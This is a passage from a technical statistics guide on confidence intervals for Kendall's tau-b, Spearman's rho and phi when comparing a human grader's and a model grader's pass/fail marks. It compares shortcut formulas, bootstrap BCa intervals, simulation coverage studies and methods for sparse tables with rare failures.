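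| Formula | Variance on the Fisher scale | 95% interval | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieller and colleagues, tau | 0.437/(n − 4) | 0.52 to 0.68 | 54% |
| Fieller and colleagues, rho | 1.06/(n − 3) | 0.46 to 0.72 | 75% |
| Caruso and Cliff, rho | 1/(n − 2) + \|z\|/(6n + 4√n) | 0.46 to 0.72 | 76% |
| Bonett and Wright, rho | (1 + rho²/2)/(n − 3) | 0.45 to 0.73 | 77% |
| Contributions from the table of grades | 0.179² | 0.34 to 0.78 | 95% |

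The implied coverage comes from comparing standard errors. The first rho shortcut extends 0.205 in each direction on the Fisher scale. If the true standard error is 0.179, that is only 1.15 standard errors, and a normally distributed estimate falls within 1.15 standard errors of its true value about 75% of the time. The tau shortcut extends only 0.74 standard errors, hence 54%. (These figures assume that the estimates are normal on the Fisher scale, so the 95% in the last row is a target and not a finding.)

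The first two rows are also inconsistent, because the rho interval is more than 1.5 times as wide as the tau interval even though tau-b and rho have the same uncertainty here.

These formulas work for the data they were designed for. Bonett and Wright simulated 20,000 samples per condition from normal variables without ties, with rho between 0.1 and 0.95 and samples of 20 to 200. Their formula had coverage between 94.0% and 95.8%. The 1.06 formula's coverage stayed near 95% for moderate correlations but dropped to 89.5% at a rho of 0.95 with 20 observations.

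Bonett and Wright also state that each formula applies to normal variables or to any monotonic transformation of them. Grading impressions as pass or fail is not a monotonic transformation in the required sense, because it gives different impressions the same grade. They limit the tau formula to tau-a values below 0.8 in absolute size, and their own formula for rho to values below 0.95.

Ruscio (2008), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Spearman's Rank Correlation with Ordinal Data*, describes the three rho formulas as ad hoc adjustments to the Pearson correlation formula and doubts that any such adjustment can work well for many kinds of data. Ruscio computes the intervals with Student's t distribution instead of the normal. With 100 outputs, this widens them by only about 1%, far too little to correct the intervals in the table.

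The same formulas underestimate how many outputs a study needs. In Bonett and Wright's table, a 95% interval 0.2 wide around a coefficient of 0.6 requires 73 observations for Kendall's coefficient and 189 for Spearman's. Two graders who each pass 85% of outputs would need to grade about 490 for either coefficient.

### Why unequal pass and fail counts widen the interval

The large-sample variance of phi shows where the extra uncertainty comes from. Let p and q be the pass rates of the human and the model, and define a measure of imbalance for each:

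u = (2p − 1) / √(p(1 − p)) and v = (2q − 1) / √(q(1 − q))

Each measure is zero at a pass rate of 50% and grows as passes outnumber failures. Squaring and averaging the contributions for a two-by-two table gives

n × variance of phi = 1 − phi² + phi(1 + phi²/2)uv − ¾phi²(u² + v²)

In the running example, u and v are both 0.7/0.357 = 1.96. The resemblance to the normal multiplier is a coincidence. The terms sum to 0.6305 + 2.7676 − 2.1299 = 1.2682, which again gives a standard error of 0.113.

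When the two pass rates are equal, the formula simplifies to

n × variance of phi = (1 − phi²) + u² × phi(1 − phi)(1 − phi/2)

If both graders passed half of the outputs, the first part would be the whole variance, and the standard error of phi would be twice that of the agreement rate. The second part comes from the imbalance between passes and fails. In the example the two parts are 0.631 and 0.638, so the imbalance roughly doubles the variance.

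This happens because shared passes carry very little information when nearly all outputs pass. At a pass rate of 50%, a shared pass contributes as much as a shared failure. At 85%, a shared failure contributes 32 times as much as a shared pass, and the sample contains only ten shared failures.

Imbalance adds no variance when both pass rates are 50% or when phi is zero. Because it adds none when phi is zero, the null variance of phi is 1/(n − 1) at any pass rates, and a test of independence does not reveal the problem. With equal pass rates, imbalance also adds no variance when phi is 1, where the coefficient does not vary.

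The rho shortcuts give intervals that are too narrow even when passes and failures are equal in number, unless phi is near zero. They assume that the variance shrinks roughly in proportion to (1 − rho²)² as the association grows, as it does for normal data. For balanced pass/fail grades, it shrinks only in proportion to 1 − phi².

The constant in the tau shortcut, 0.437, is also a problem. It is close to the 4/9 that applies to unrelated rankings without ties, but the corresponding value for two pass/fail graders is 1. The shortcut's implied coverage for such graders is therefore only about 81%, even when they are unrelated.

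The next table shows both effects for the earlier example in which the graders' impressions are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. The coverage figures are for the 1957 shortcuts.

| Pass rates, human and model | Tau-b, rho and phi | Standard error, n = 100 | Implied coverage, rho shortcut | Implied coverage, tau shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.59 | 0.081 | 90% | 71% |
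| 85% and 85% | 0.54 | 0.119 | 78% | 57% |
| 85% and 95% | 0.43 | 0.131 | 80% | 59% |
| 95% and 95% | 0.47 | 0.201 | 57% | 39% |

Although the impressions behind these grades meet the normality assumption exactly, the shortcuts fail when the impressions are recorded as pass or fail. The rows with a 95% pass rate are only approximate, because a sample of 100 then contains about five failures from that grader and the large-sample formula itself becomes unreliable.

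A longer scale on one side can help. Signorell, in *Kendall's tau-b*, uses an example from the SAS manual with 161 observations in two rows and five columns. We can read it as a human's pass/fail marks against a model's five grades:

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human fails | 26 | 26 | 23 | 18 | 9 |
| Human passes | 6 | 7 | 9 | 14 | 23 |

For this table, tau-b is 0.337 with a standard error of 0.064, and rho is 0.377 with a standard error of 0.072. The 1.06 shortcut would do little harm for rho, where its implied coverage is 94%, but the implied coverage of the 0.437 shortcut for tau-b is 85%. The table favours the shortcuts because the association is moderate, the model uses its five grades almost equally often, and the human passes 37% of the outputs rather than 85% or 95%.

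### What the software reports

Most packages report a p-value for tau-b or rho but no interval. Pohle and colleagues note that R's standard correlation test gives an interval only for the Pearson correlation. The same is true of SciPy, the scientific library for Python, whose Kendall and Spearman functions return only a coefficient and a p-value.

Coding passes as 1 and failures as 0 and computing the Pearson correlation does not avoid this problem. The coefficient is correct, but the default interval assumes normal data and uses the variance 1/(n − 3). In the running example, the interval is 0.47 to 0.72, and its implied coverage is about 73%. The Pearson correlation of the midranks gives the same interval.

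SAS describes its CORR procedure as providing tests for Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, and its FREQ procedure as also providing standard errors and confidence limits. FREQ uses the correct non-null standard error but computes the limits by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors on the original scale, which gives 0.39 to 0.83 in the running example. To get the Fisher interval of 0.34 to 0.78, the user can apply the four steps above to this standard error. The other standard error in the output is for the test of zero association and would give the wrong interval.

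The tau-b function in Signorell's R package DescTools gives a confidence interval only if the user requests a confidence level. Its documentation, like that of SAS, cites Brown and Benedetti and other work on tables of counts. Pohle and colleagues provide an R package, RCor, for their intervals. To check any of these programs quickly, a user can enter the running example and see whether the standard error is between about 0.11 and 0.12.

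R-bloggers' *CIs for Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* offers R functions for these shortcuts that need only the coefficient and the number of paired observations. They are useful when the data behind a published coefficient are unavailable, but with only those two inputs they cannot account for ties. If a paper on pass/fail graders reports phi, both pass rates and the sample size, a reader can reconstruct the two-by-two table, up to rounding, and get a better interval from the variance formula for phi.

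## How often the intervals contain the true value

The coverage figures given so far for the shortcut formulas, such as 54% and 75%, rest on the assumption that the coefficient follows a normal distribution. Simulation does not require this assumption. The researcher sets up a population of paired grades, calculates its true coefficient, draws thousands of samples, computes an interval from each and counts how many intervals contain the true value.

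Coverage estimated by simulation has random error. If the true coverage is 95%, an estimate from 1,000 samples will usually fall between 93.6% and 96.4%. With 20,000 samples, the range narrows to between 94.7% and 95.3%. Some of the studies below test 90% intervals instead, for which the standard error with 1,000 samples is about one percentage point.

### Data without ties

For untied data, the standard error estimated from each output's net concordance did best in the simulations by Long and Cliff.

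Pohle and colleagues also tested their intervals on untied data, with 1,000 samples per condition and a nominal level of 90%. For 50 pairs of normal measurements with a true tau of 0.8, coverage was 90.3% without the Fisher transformation and 91.2% with it. Coverage was lower for Cauchy distributions, which produce extreme values so often that they have no mean. With 50 pairs and the same tau, it was 83.7%, or 86.1% with the transformation, and it took 800 pairs to reach 89.5%. Coverage can therefore fall short even without ties. Ranks don't depend on how extreme a value is, so the shortfall must come from how the disagreements are spread over the ranking.

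### The shortcuts on four and five grades

According to Ruscio, only Woods (2007) had tested intervals for Spearman's rho on ordinal data before Ruscio's own study. Woods took 32 populations from real data. In half of them, both variables had five categories, and in the rest, one variable had four categories and the other had five. The true rho ranged from about zero to 0.81, and the samples contained 25, 50, 75 or 100 observations. Woods built the intervals from the three shortcut formulas for rho.

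Woods's 2008 correction replaces the original results for rho. In the correction, Bonett and Wright's formula did slightly better than the other two, but nominal 95% intervals covered the true value less than 90% of the time in many conditions. Coverage fell further as rho rose, as expected from the variance formulas.

Woods used a different population for each sample size, so a difference in coverage between 25 and 100 observations could also reflect different grade proportions or a different rho. Ruscio therefore added populations in which these features varied separately, and also tested a method that needs no variance formula.

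### How a bootstrap interval works

The *bootstrap* treats the sample as if it were the population. From n graded outputs, the computer draws n outputs at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It computes the coefficient for this new sample, then repeats this, typically 2,000 times. The distribution of these coefficients is an estimate of the sampling distribution.

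Each resampled output must keep both its human grade and its model grade. Resampling the two sets of grades separately would destroy the association between them, as shuffling does in a permutation test, and the resampled coefficients would be distributed around zero instead of around the observed coefficient.

The *percentile* method sorts the bootstrap coefficients and cuts off 2.5% at each end. In Ruscio's example, a sample of 50 has a rho of 0.72, but the population it was drawn from has a true rho of 0.50, with five skewed grades on each variable. The 50th and 1,950th of the 2,000 sorted values were 0.53 and 0.86, so the percentile interval misses the true value. Bonett and Wright's formula gives an interval of 0.53 to 0.85, which also misses it.

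A coefficient well above zero usually has a sampling distribution with a longer tail on the lower side, and the percentile method makes no allowance for this. The *BCa* method (bias-corrected and accelerated) reads its limits from the same sorted list but at different positions. It works as follows:

1. Find the share of bootstrap coefficients below the observed one, and convert it to a normal quantile, z₀. If exactly half lie below, z₀ is zero. In the example z₀ is −0.085, which means that about 47% lay below.
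2. Leave out one output at a time and recompute the coefficient, as the jackknife does. Let eᵢ be the average of these values minus the value without output i. The *acceleration* is a = Σeᵢ³ / [6 × (Σeᵢ²)^1.5]. It resembles a measure of skewness and shows how fast the standard error changes as the true coefficient changes. In the example a is −0.038.
3. For each limit, start from the usual normal quantile q, which is −1.96 or 1.96, and compute the adjusted quantile z₀ + (z₀ + q) / (1 − a(z₀ + q)).
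4. Convert the adjusted quantile back to a share, and read the coefficient at that position in the sorted list.

For the lower limit, z₀ + q is −2.045, and the adjusted quantile is −0.085 − 2.045/0.922 = −2.30. This corresponds to a share of 1.1%, so the limit moves from the 50th value to the 21st. The upper limit moves from the 1,950th value to about the 1,905th. The BCa interval is 0.49 to 0.84, which just includes the true value of 0.50. This example shows the direction of the correction, but one sample can't establish how well the method works. BCa and percentile intervals are the same when both z₀ and a are zero.

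The corrections are smaller in the running example, where a human and a model each pass 85 of 100 outputs. The value of a is −0.011, and z₀ is also slightly negative. The percentile interval for tau-b is roughly 0.36 to 0.82, and the BCa interval is roughly 0.34 to 0.80. The Fisher interval from the table of grades was 0.34 to 0.78, so the bootstrap and the formula give similar intervals.

### Ruscio's test of the bootstrap

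Ruscio compared BCa intervals with the three shortcuts in 176 conditions, 32 of which came from Woods. The other 144 combined three shapes of grade distribution, two table sizes (5 × 5 and 4 × 5), six values of rho from 0 to 0.9, and samples of 25, 50, 100 and 200. The distributions were skewed, symmetric with a single peak, or uniform. In the skewed distributions, the most common of five grades accounted for 55% of cases.

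Each condition had 1,000 samples, each with 2,000 bootstrap draws. Ruscio classed coverage as too low or too high when it fell outside 93.65–96.35%, the range that random error would allow for a true 95% interval. The table gives the number of conditions in which coverage was too low and, for comparison, the total number in which it was too high. The tie rates follow from the grade proportions.

| Populations | Tie rate | BCa bootstrap | Fieller and colleagues | Caruso and Cliff | Bonett and Wright |
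|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woods's (32 conditions) | varied | 3 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Skewed (48) | 0.37–0.43 | 2 | 24 | 24 | 19 |
| Symmetric, one peak (48) | 0.27–0.28 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| All grades equally used (48) | 0.20–0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Too low, all 176** | | 8 | 41 | 39 | 33 |
| **Too high, all 176** | | 10 | 22 | 19 | 45 |

The bootstrap stayed within the limits in 158 conditions (90%), slightly below the roughly 95% expected from a perfectly calibrated method. The shortcuts stayed within them in 56% to 67% of conditions.

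When graders used all grades equally often, every method's intervals contained the true value often enough in every condition. With skewed grades, intervals from the two older shortcuts contained it too rarely in half of the conditions. In these skewed populations, the shortcuts did about as well as the bootstrap up to a rho of 0.3, but modestly worse at 0.5, substantially worse at 0.7 and far worse at 0.9.

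Ruscio writes that the shortcut formulas' coverage was too low two to three times as often as it was too high. The counts roughly support this for the two older formulas. Coverage for Bonett and Wright's formula was too high more often than too low, because its intervals were often wider than necessary when the grade distribution was symmetric. However, its coverage was far too low in 24 conditions and far too high in 11.

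Ruscio suspects that the variance formulas and the assumed shape of the sampling distribution caused the low coverage. Bias in the coefficient is an unlikely cause, because rho averaged only 0.0024 below its true value across the 176 conditions.

The bootstrap was weakest with small samples. All four of its failures in Woods's populations occurred with 25 observations. Ruscio advises BCa intervals for samples of at least about 50, for any rho from 0 to 0.9. Ruscio found that the shortcuts generally had good coverage until rho reached 0.5 with skewed grades or 0.7 with symmetric ones. For small, skewed samples with a large rho, Ruscio advises reporting no interval.

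Ruscio left out the percentile method because the sampling distribution was expected to be asymmetric, so these results support only BCa. *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* compared several bootstrap intervals for rho on count data and found that the choice of interval mattered.

In this 2015 study, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91.3% to 94.3% of the time, depending on the bootstrap method, for 50 pairs of Poisson counts with a correlation of 0.75. With 10 pairs and a correlation of 0.5 or less, almost every method produced intervals that averaged more than 1 wide, over half of the scale from −1 to 1.

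### Standard errors from the table of grades

A standard error computed from the full table of grades should do better than the shortcuts when grades are skewed. Ornstein and Lyhagen (2016), in *Asymptotic Properties of Spearman’s Rank Correlation for Variables with Finite Support*, derived such a standard error for rho and tested it on two five-point scales with a true rho of 0.42. The five grades were equally common on one scale, while the other had half of all cases in a single grade and a tie rate of 0.34.

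They drew 20,000 samples of each size and tested the true value at the 5% level. Such a test rejects the true value exactly when the plain 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side, misses it. Their rejection rates therefore translate directly into coverage:

| Outputs | Standard error from the formula | Standard error from the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90.7% | 94.0% |
| 50 | 92.9% | 94.6% |
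| 100 | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| 200 | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| 400 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| 800 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

The intervals in the bootstrap column are simpler than BCa intervals because they use only the standard deviation of the bootstrap coefficients and the usual normal multiplier. They were clearly better with 25 or 50 outputs, but the difference had almost disappeared at 200.

The formula has problems in small samples mostly because the evaluator has to estimate the population's grade table from the same outputs used to calculate the coefficient. A sample that gives a poor coefficient can therefore also give a poor standard error. With 25 outputs, the actual variance of rho was only about 5% larger than the large-sample theory predicts, and that difference alone would barely change the coverage.

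Ornstein and Lyhagen also compared the two standard errors on four published tables with two to four categories per variable. The variances differed by less than 2% in three tables and by about 16% in the fourth. One of the four tables, which records first and second pneumonia infections in 156 calves, has two categories per variable, as pass/fail grades do. Its rho is 0.40. The formula gave a variance of 0.26/n, while the approximation behind MATLAB's correlation test, which assumes independence and no ties, gave about 0.93/n. An interval based on that approximation would be almost twice as wide as it should be.

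### Stronger association and heavier ties

Pohle and colleagues varied the strength of association more widely. They tested nominal 90% intervals for rho and gamma on the three kinds of discrete data they had used for their independence tests. The next table shows the coverage for rho, first for the plain interval and then with the Fisher transformation.

| Data | Outputs | True rho 0 | True rho 0.4 | True rho 0.8 |
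|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson counts | 50 | 87.5% / 88.8% | 87.1% / 88.5% | 85.5% / 87.7% |
| | 200 | 90.5% / 90.5% | 88.2% / 88.2% | 86.4% / 87.1% |
| | 800 | 89.5% / 89.5% | 89.1% / 88.7% | 89.5% / 89.9% |
| Zipf (heavy-tailed) counts | 50 | 86.3% / 87.9% | 83.7% / 86.1% | 84.3% / 83.4% |
| | 200 | 89.1% / 89.1% | 89.6% / 90.6% | 83.6% / 85.2% |
| | 800 | 89.4% / 89.4% | 89.0% / 88.6% | 86.8% / 86.4% |
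| Skellam (differences of counts) | 50 | 87.1% / 88.0% | 88.9% / 89.8% | 83.8% / 84.2% |
| | 200 | 89.8% / 90.0% | 90.8% / 91.6% | 87.4% / 88.3% |
| | 800 | 89.7% / 89.7% | 88.5% / 88.6% | 90.2% / 90.3% |

The coverage rates have a standard error of about one percentage point, so many of their differences from 90% could be due to chance. The shortfalls at a rho of 0.8 are too large and consistent to be chance. With 50 outputs, the plain intervals missed the true value about 15% of the time instead of 10%. The Fisher transformation usually raised coverage by a point or two.

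The shortfall in coverage had disappeared by 800 outputs for Poisson and Skellam data, but not for Zipf data with a rho of 0.8, where the transformation made no clear difference. This is a problem for AI evaluation because the Zipf data come closest to grades that pile up on one value. About 61% of the Zipf values are zero and a few are very large, so the outputs that determine the coefficient are rare even in a big sample.

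Pohle and colleagues conclude that their intervals perform very well for independent data and should be the method of choice. This is fair when the association is weak or moderate. But the simulations suggest that when a model grader's scores closely track a human's, a nominal 90% interval may contain the true value only 84–88% of the time unless the sample has several hundred outputs.

### Intervals for related coefficients

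Pohle and colleagues' intervals for gamma behaved much like those for rho in small samples. With 50 Poisson pairs and a gamma of 0.8, coverage was 83.2% without the Fisher transformation and 86.8% with it. But on the Zipf data, gamma's coverage with the transformation was close to 90%, even with only 50 pairs.

In 2009, Woods studied small-sample variances for gamma and related coefficients, including tau-b. Van der Ark and van Aert (2015), in *Comparing confidence intervals for Goodman and Kruskal's gamma coefficient*, report that Woods found poorer coverage for gamma than for the other coefficients in very small samples.

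In one simulation study, the standard Goodman–Kruskal interval and the Cliff-consistent interval often had poor coverage for gamma. Score and profile-likelihood intervals, which include the values of gamma that fit the observed table well enough, did best. Their coverage was close to the nominal level, but the computation often failed for sparse tables. This is a serious limitation for grades with a high pass rate, where some cells of the table may be nearly empty.

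The good record of the Cliff-consistent variance on untied data therefore does not carry over to every coefficient on coarse grades.

For two pass/fail graders, Bonett and Price (2007) proposed a coefficient that converts the odds ratio to a scale from −1 to 1 and tends to be close to phi (*Statistical Inference for Generalized Yule Coefficients in 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*). Their interval for it performed much better than the plain intervals in statistical packages. An evaluator could report this coefficient instead of phi, but its interval does not apply to phi or tau-b, which estimate different quantities.

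### Coverage at the tie rate of the running example

The stated grade distributions in the simulations by Ruscio, by Ornstein and Lyhagen, and by Pohle and colleagues have tie rates between 0.20 and 0.43, well below the 0.745 in the running example, where two graders each pass 85% of outputs. None of the three studies simulated two pass/fail graders. Ruscio thought it unlikely that anyone would choose Spearman's rho for such data, but suggested that the bootstrap might work well for small tables.

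Pohle and colleagues also left tau-b out of their interval simulations, because they tested only coefficients whose maximum possible value is at or near 1. This leaves no gap for pass/fail grades, because tau-b, rho and phi are then equal and have the same standard error.

With pass/fail grades, we can calculate the coverage without simulating. A sample of 100 outputs can produce only 176,851 different tables. Each table has a known probability and gives one interval, so the coverage is the total probability of the tables whose interval contains the true value. The results below use the population of the running example, whose true coefficient is 0.608. They are approximate because the calculation splits each sample's disagreements evenly between the two kinds.

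| Outputs | Interval | Coverage | Interval lies entirely below the true value | Interval lies entirely above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fisher | about 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 100 | Plain | about 93% | 2% | 5% |
| 50 | Fisher | about 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | Plain | about 90% | 3% | 7% |

Intervals can be calibrated even when the tie rate is high. At this tie rate, the standard error from the table of grades works well if the evaluator combines it with the Fisher transformation. The 1957 shortcut for rho has an implied coverage of 75% for the same data.

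The transformation matters more here than in most of Pohle and colleagues' conditions. It corrects the plain interval most in samples with unusually few disagreements, where the coefficient is too high and the standard error too small. With 50 outputs, about one sample in 200 contains no disagreement. In those samples, the coefficient is 1, the estimated standard error is zero, and neither interval is usable. The table counts these samples as misses.

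If an evaluator claims that a grader's correlation with a human is "at least" the lower limit, the claim is false only when the whole interval lies above the true value. For a 95% interval, this should happen 2.5% of the time. With the plain interval, it happens about twice that often at 100 outputs and three times that often at 50. With the Fisher interval, it happens less than 2.5% of the time, so the claim is cautious.

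### Which method, and from what sample size

With four or five possible grades, the evidence is strongest for BCa intervals when there are at least about 50 outputs. From about 100 outputs, the formula-based standard error is a good alternative if the association is moderate and the Fisher transformation is used. When the coefficient is near 0.8 and the grades are concentrated on one value, coverage may be a few percentage points too low even with 800 outputs.

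For two pass/fail graders with pass rates around 85%, the formula with the Fisher transformation is adequate with about 50 or more outputs. This threshold depends on the pass rate, because it applies when both graders fail about five of the outputs and disagree on about five others. At a pass rate of 95%, each grader would fail only two or three of 50 outputs.

The shortcuts are acceptable for rho when the grades are used fairly evenly or when rho is below about 0.3. Neither condition is likely to hold for a useful model grader on a test that most outputs pass. With 25 outputs, no method was reliable across all conditions, although the bootstrap came closest.

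An evaluator whose data differ from all of these cases can run a simulation. Treating the observed table of grades as the population, the evaluator draws several thousand samples of the same size, computes an interval from each, and counts how many intervals contain the observed coefficient. If only 88% of nominal 95% intervals contain it, the intervals are too short for data of this kind. The check is less informative when the observed table has an empty cell, because that cell will be empty in every simulated sample.

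## When almost every output receives the same grade

On a test that models nearly always pass, some cells of the table of grades are almost empty. Suppose a human grader and a model grader each fail 4% of outputs. In the population, both pass 94.5%, both fail 2.5%, and each grader alone fails another 1.5%. Phi, tau-b and rho are all 0.61, as in the running example, where each grader failed 15%. But a sample of 50 outputs contains on average only two that the human fails and about one that both graders fail. Methods that worked well at a 15% failure rate can give no interval, or one that is far too short or in the wrong place.

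### The number of failures matters more than n

The variance formula for phi shows why the number of outputs is a poor guide to precision. When the two pass rates are equal and the failure rate f is small, the largest part of the variance is roughly

phi(1 − phi)(1 − phi/2) / (n × f)

and n × f is the number of failures to expect from each grader. If phi is 0.6, the standard error is 0.135 with 100 outputs and a 10% failure rate, and 0.130 with 1,000 outputs and a 1% failure rate. Both samples contain about ten failures per grader. Grading ten times as many outputs improves the precision by only 4%.

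Anglin makes the same point about recall, which here is the share of outputs failed by the human that the model also fails. The sample size for recall is the number of outputs the human failed. With 20 such outputs and a true recall of 0.95, the percentile bootstrap had 66% coverage, no better than the plain interval. To estimate a recall of 0.90 to within 0.1 either way, an evaluator needs about 40 outputs that the human failed, which means grading 1,000 outputs if the human fails 4% of them.

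Other simulations link poor coverage to rare grades. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) examined the percentile bootstrap's worst coverage failures with 50 test cases. All of the failures for accuracy, and 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy, came from imbalanced datasets. *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification* (2025) found that coverage also fell in small, imbalanced samples with more than two categories, although the Fisher transformation improved it.

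When there are few failures, a single grade can also change the coefficient substantially. Suppose that out of 100 outputs, both graders fail one and each fails one other alone. Phi is 0.49, but it would be −0.01 if the model had passed the output that both failed, or 0.70 if it had instead passed the output that it alone failed. In the running example, changing one of the model's grades moves phi by at most about 0.05. An evaluator with only a handful of failures should therefore check those grades before interpreting the coefficient.

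### Samples without a coefficient

If one grader gives every output the same grade, it separates no pairs and its midranks are all equal. Tau-b and rho are then undefined, because the numerator and denominator of each are zero. A grader with a 96% pass rate passes all 50 outputs in a sample with probability 0.96⁵⁰, or 13%. In the population above, at least one of the two graders does so in 20% of samples.

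If the human failed two of 50 outputs, a bootstrap resample misses both with probability (48/50)⁵⁰, again 13%, and the coefficient is then undefined. Some programs stop with an error, while others skip such resamples or record a zero, so the interval can depend on the software. Skipping them leaves an interval based only on resamples that contain at least one failure.

Discarding undefined samples from a simulation also changes what coverage means. In *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024) tested intervals for phi on a million samples per condition, with the rarer true grade making up 10% of cases. They left out every sample that gave no interval, which for the Fisher interval included samples with a coefficient of exactly 1. The next table shows their results for a true phi of 0.8, with a recalculation that counts the omitted samples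 as misses.

| Outputs | Interval | Samples left out | Reported coverage | Coverage if omitted samples are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Plain | 0.5% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| 50 | Fisher | 11.0% | 94.1% | 83.7% |
| 100 | Plain | below 0.01% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| 100 | Fisher | 0.9% | 96.0% | 95.1% |

The reported figures measure how often the interval contains the true value among samples that produce an interval. Leaving out the other samples accounts for all of the Fisher interval's apparent advantage with 50 outputs, but the advantage is real with 100. The reported figures suit an evaluator who will report "no interval" for the samples left out. The last column is the better guide for an evaluator who needs an interval from every sample.

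An interval of −1 to 1 for a sample with an undefined coefficient would count as a success and raise the coverage, but would give the evaluator no information. A simulation report should therefore state how many samples had undefined coefficients and how they were counted.

### Perfect agreement and empty cells

When the graders agree on every output and both grades occur, the coefficient is 1. Every output contributes zero to the variance, so the estimated standard error is zero and the plain interval is the single point 1. The Fisher transformation of 1 is infinite. Every bootstrap resample with a defined coefficient also gives 1, and the BCa method cannot correct this because its acceleration becomes 0/0.

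A sample with no shared failures can be even more misleading, because its interval looks normal. Suppose that, of 50 outputs, the human fails one and the model fails a different one. Phi is −0.02 with a standard error of 0.014, so the plain interval runs from −0.05 to 0.01. The population value could easily be 0.61, even though this interval looks like strong evidence of no association. The standard error is calculated as if shared failures were impossible, and a bootstrap has the same problem because it only redraws outputs from the sample.

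These problems are common in the population described above, where each grader fails 4% of outputs:

| Outputs | Coefficient undefined | Perfect agreement | Both graders fail something, but never the same output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 16% | 8% | 44% |
| 100 | 3% | 4% | 5% | 12% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

With 50 outputs, the usual intervals therefore have at most 56% coverage, even if they contain the true value in every sample where they don't break down. With 200 outputs and about eight failures per grader, these breakdowns are rare.

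### A lower bound from the rule of three

When two graders agree on every output in a sample, the sample still gives an upper bound on how often they disagree in the population. If they disagree on a share δ of outputs, a sample of n contains no disagreement with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives a δ of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation, called the *rule of three*, gives the upper limit of the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval when the count is zero. With 100 outputs and no disagreements, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the graders disagree on at most about 3% of outputs.

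If both graders fail a share f of outputs, a disagreement rate of δ corresponds to

phi = 1 − δ / (2f(1 − f))

With δ at 3%, phi is 0.88 if each grader fails 15% of outputs and 0.61 if each fails 4%. Perfect agreement on 100 outputs therefore supports a much weaker claim when failures are rare. Assuming equal failure rates is cautious, because phi is higher if most disagreements are of one kind.

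This calculation treats f as known, although the evaluator may have estimated it from four failures. A second version avoids most of that problem by considering only the k outputs that at least one grader failed. Let s be the share of such outputs in the population that both graders fail. All k are shared failures with probability sᵏ, so the 95% lower bound for s is 0.05^(1/k). When failures are rare and equally common for both graders, phi is approximately 2s/(1 + s):

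| Shared failures, no disagreements | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for phi | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

This calculation does not use the number of outputs, so ten shared failures give the same bound in a sample of 200 as in a sample of 1,000.

Both versions are one-sided. The lower limit of a two-sided 95% interval uses 3.7/n instead of 3/n, which lowers the bounds for 100 outputs from 0.88 and 0.61 to 0.86 and 0.53. If an evaluator uses the rule only after seeing perfect agreement, and a Fisher interval otherwise, the coverage of this combined method would need a separate check.

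### Score and profile-likelihood intervals

Two standard methods avoid the zero standard error by testing each possible value of the coefficient in turn. For a candidate value such as 0.7, they work as follows:

1. Consider every population table whose coefficient is 0.7, and find the one that makes the observed counts most probable.
2. The *profile-likelihood* method compares that probability with the highest probability any table can give. It keeps 0.7 if twice the logarithm of their ratio is at most 3.84.
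3. The *score* method instead compares the observed counts with the counts expected under the table from step 1. It keeps 0.7 if Pearson's chi-squared statistic is at most 3.84.

Each confidence interval for phi contains every value that its test does not reject. For 100 outputs with perfect agreement, the profile-likelihood interval runs from 0.76 to 1 with four shared failures and from 0.93 to 1 with fifteen. The corresponding score intervals start lower, at 0.66 and 0.86.

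The profile-likelihood intervals are too narrow here. When a sample contains no disagreements, the upper limit for the disagreement rate is only about 1.9/n. If the true rate were just above that limit, almost 15% of samples would still contain no disagreements, but a two-sided interval should allow only 2.5% on each side. The score limits are closer to those from the rule of three.

These two methods did best in van der Ark and van Aert's simulations but often failed on sparse tables. The simulations covered only gamma.

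Lui and Cumberland developed five other large-sample intervals for gamma. In their simulations, the interval that combines a logarithmic transformation with a further monotonic function performed best, except when gamma was large and the sample small. Many evaluations with few failures fall under that exception. For two pass/fail graders, gamma is also called Yule's Q, and its precision depends heavily on the count in the smallest cell. In *Measuring Dependence between Events*, Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024) use data on 357 smallpox patients, only two of whom had been vaccinated and died. Gamma is 0.86, with a 90% interval from 0.59 to 0.96.

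In principle, the score and profile-likelihood methods also work for tau-b and rho. *Score and profile likelihood confidence intervals for contingency table parameters* (Lang, 2008) describes a general algorithm for quantities calculated from a table of counts. Qiansheng Zhu's R function *ci.table* implements it for any coefficient the user can write as a function of the cell probabilities, and its documentation includes an example with a Pearson correlation on a three-by-four table.

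If the calculation fails, the function adds 0.03 to every cell, then 0.06 and so on, and extrapolates the resulting limits back to an added value of zero. It then displays a warning that it did not use the original data. Sparse grades may often require this fallback, so a limit with that warning is less trustworthy.

### Added counts and Bayesian intervals

A simpler remedy is to add a small *pseudo-count* to every cell so none is empty. Anglin tested this for F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, when 10% of cases were positive. The ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage with 30 to 100 cases. Adding one count to each of the four cells before resampling brought coverage to about 95% in almost every condition.

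If failures are the positive class and each grader fails a share f of outputs, then phi = (F1 − f)/(1 − f), which is close to F1 when f is small. The result is therefore encouraging for pass/fail grades, although it does not establish the coverage of an interval for phi.

Too large a pseudo-count can reduce coverage. When Anglin added two successes and two failures, instead of one of each, to samples used to estimate a single proportion, coverage sometimes fell as low as 25% for samples under 50 with a true proportion of 0.9 or more. The larger addition pulled the intervals too far towards one half.

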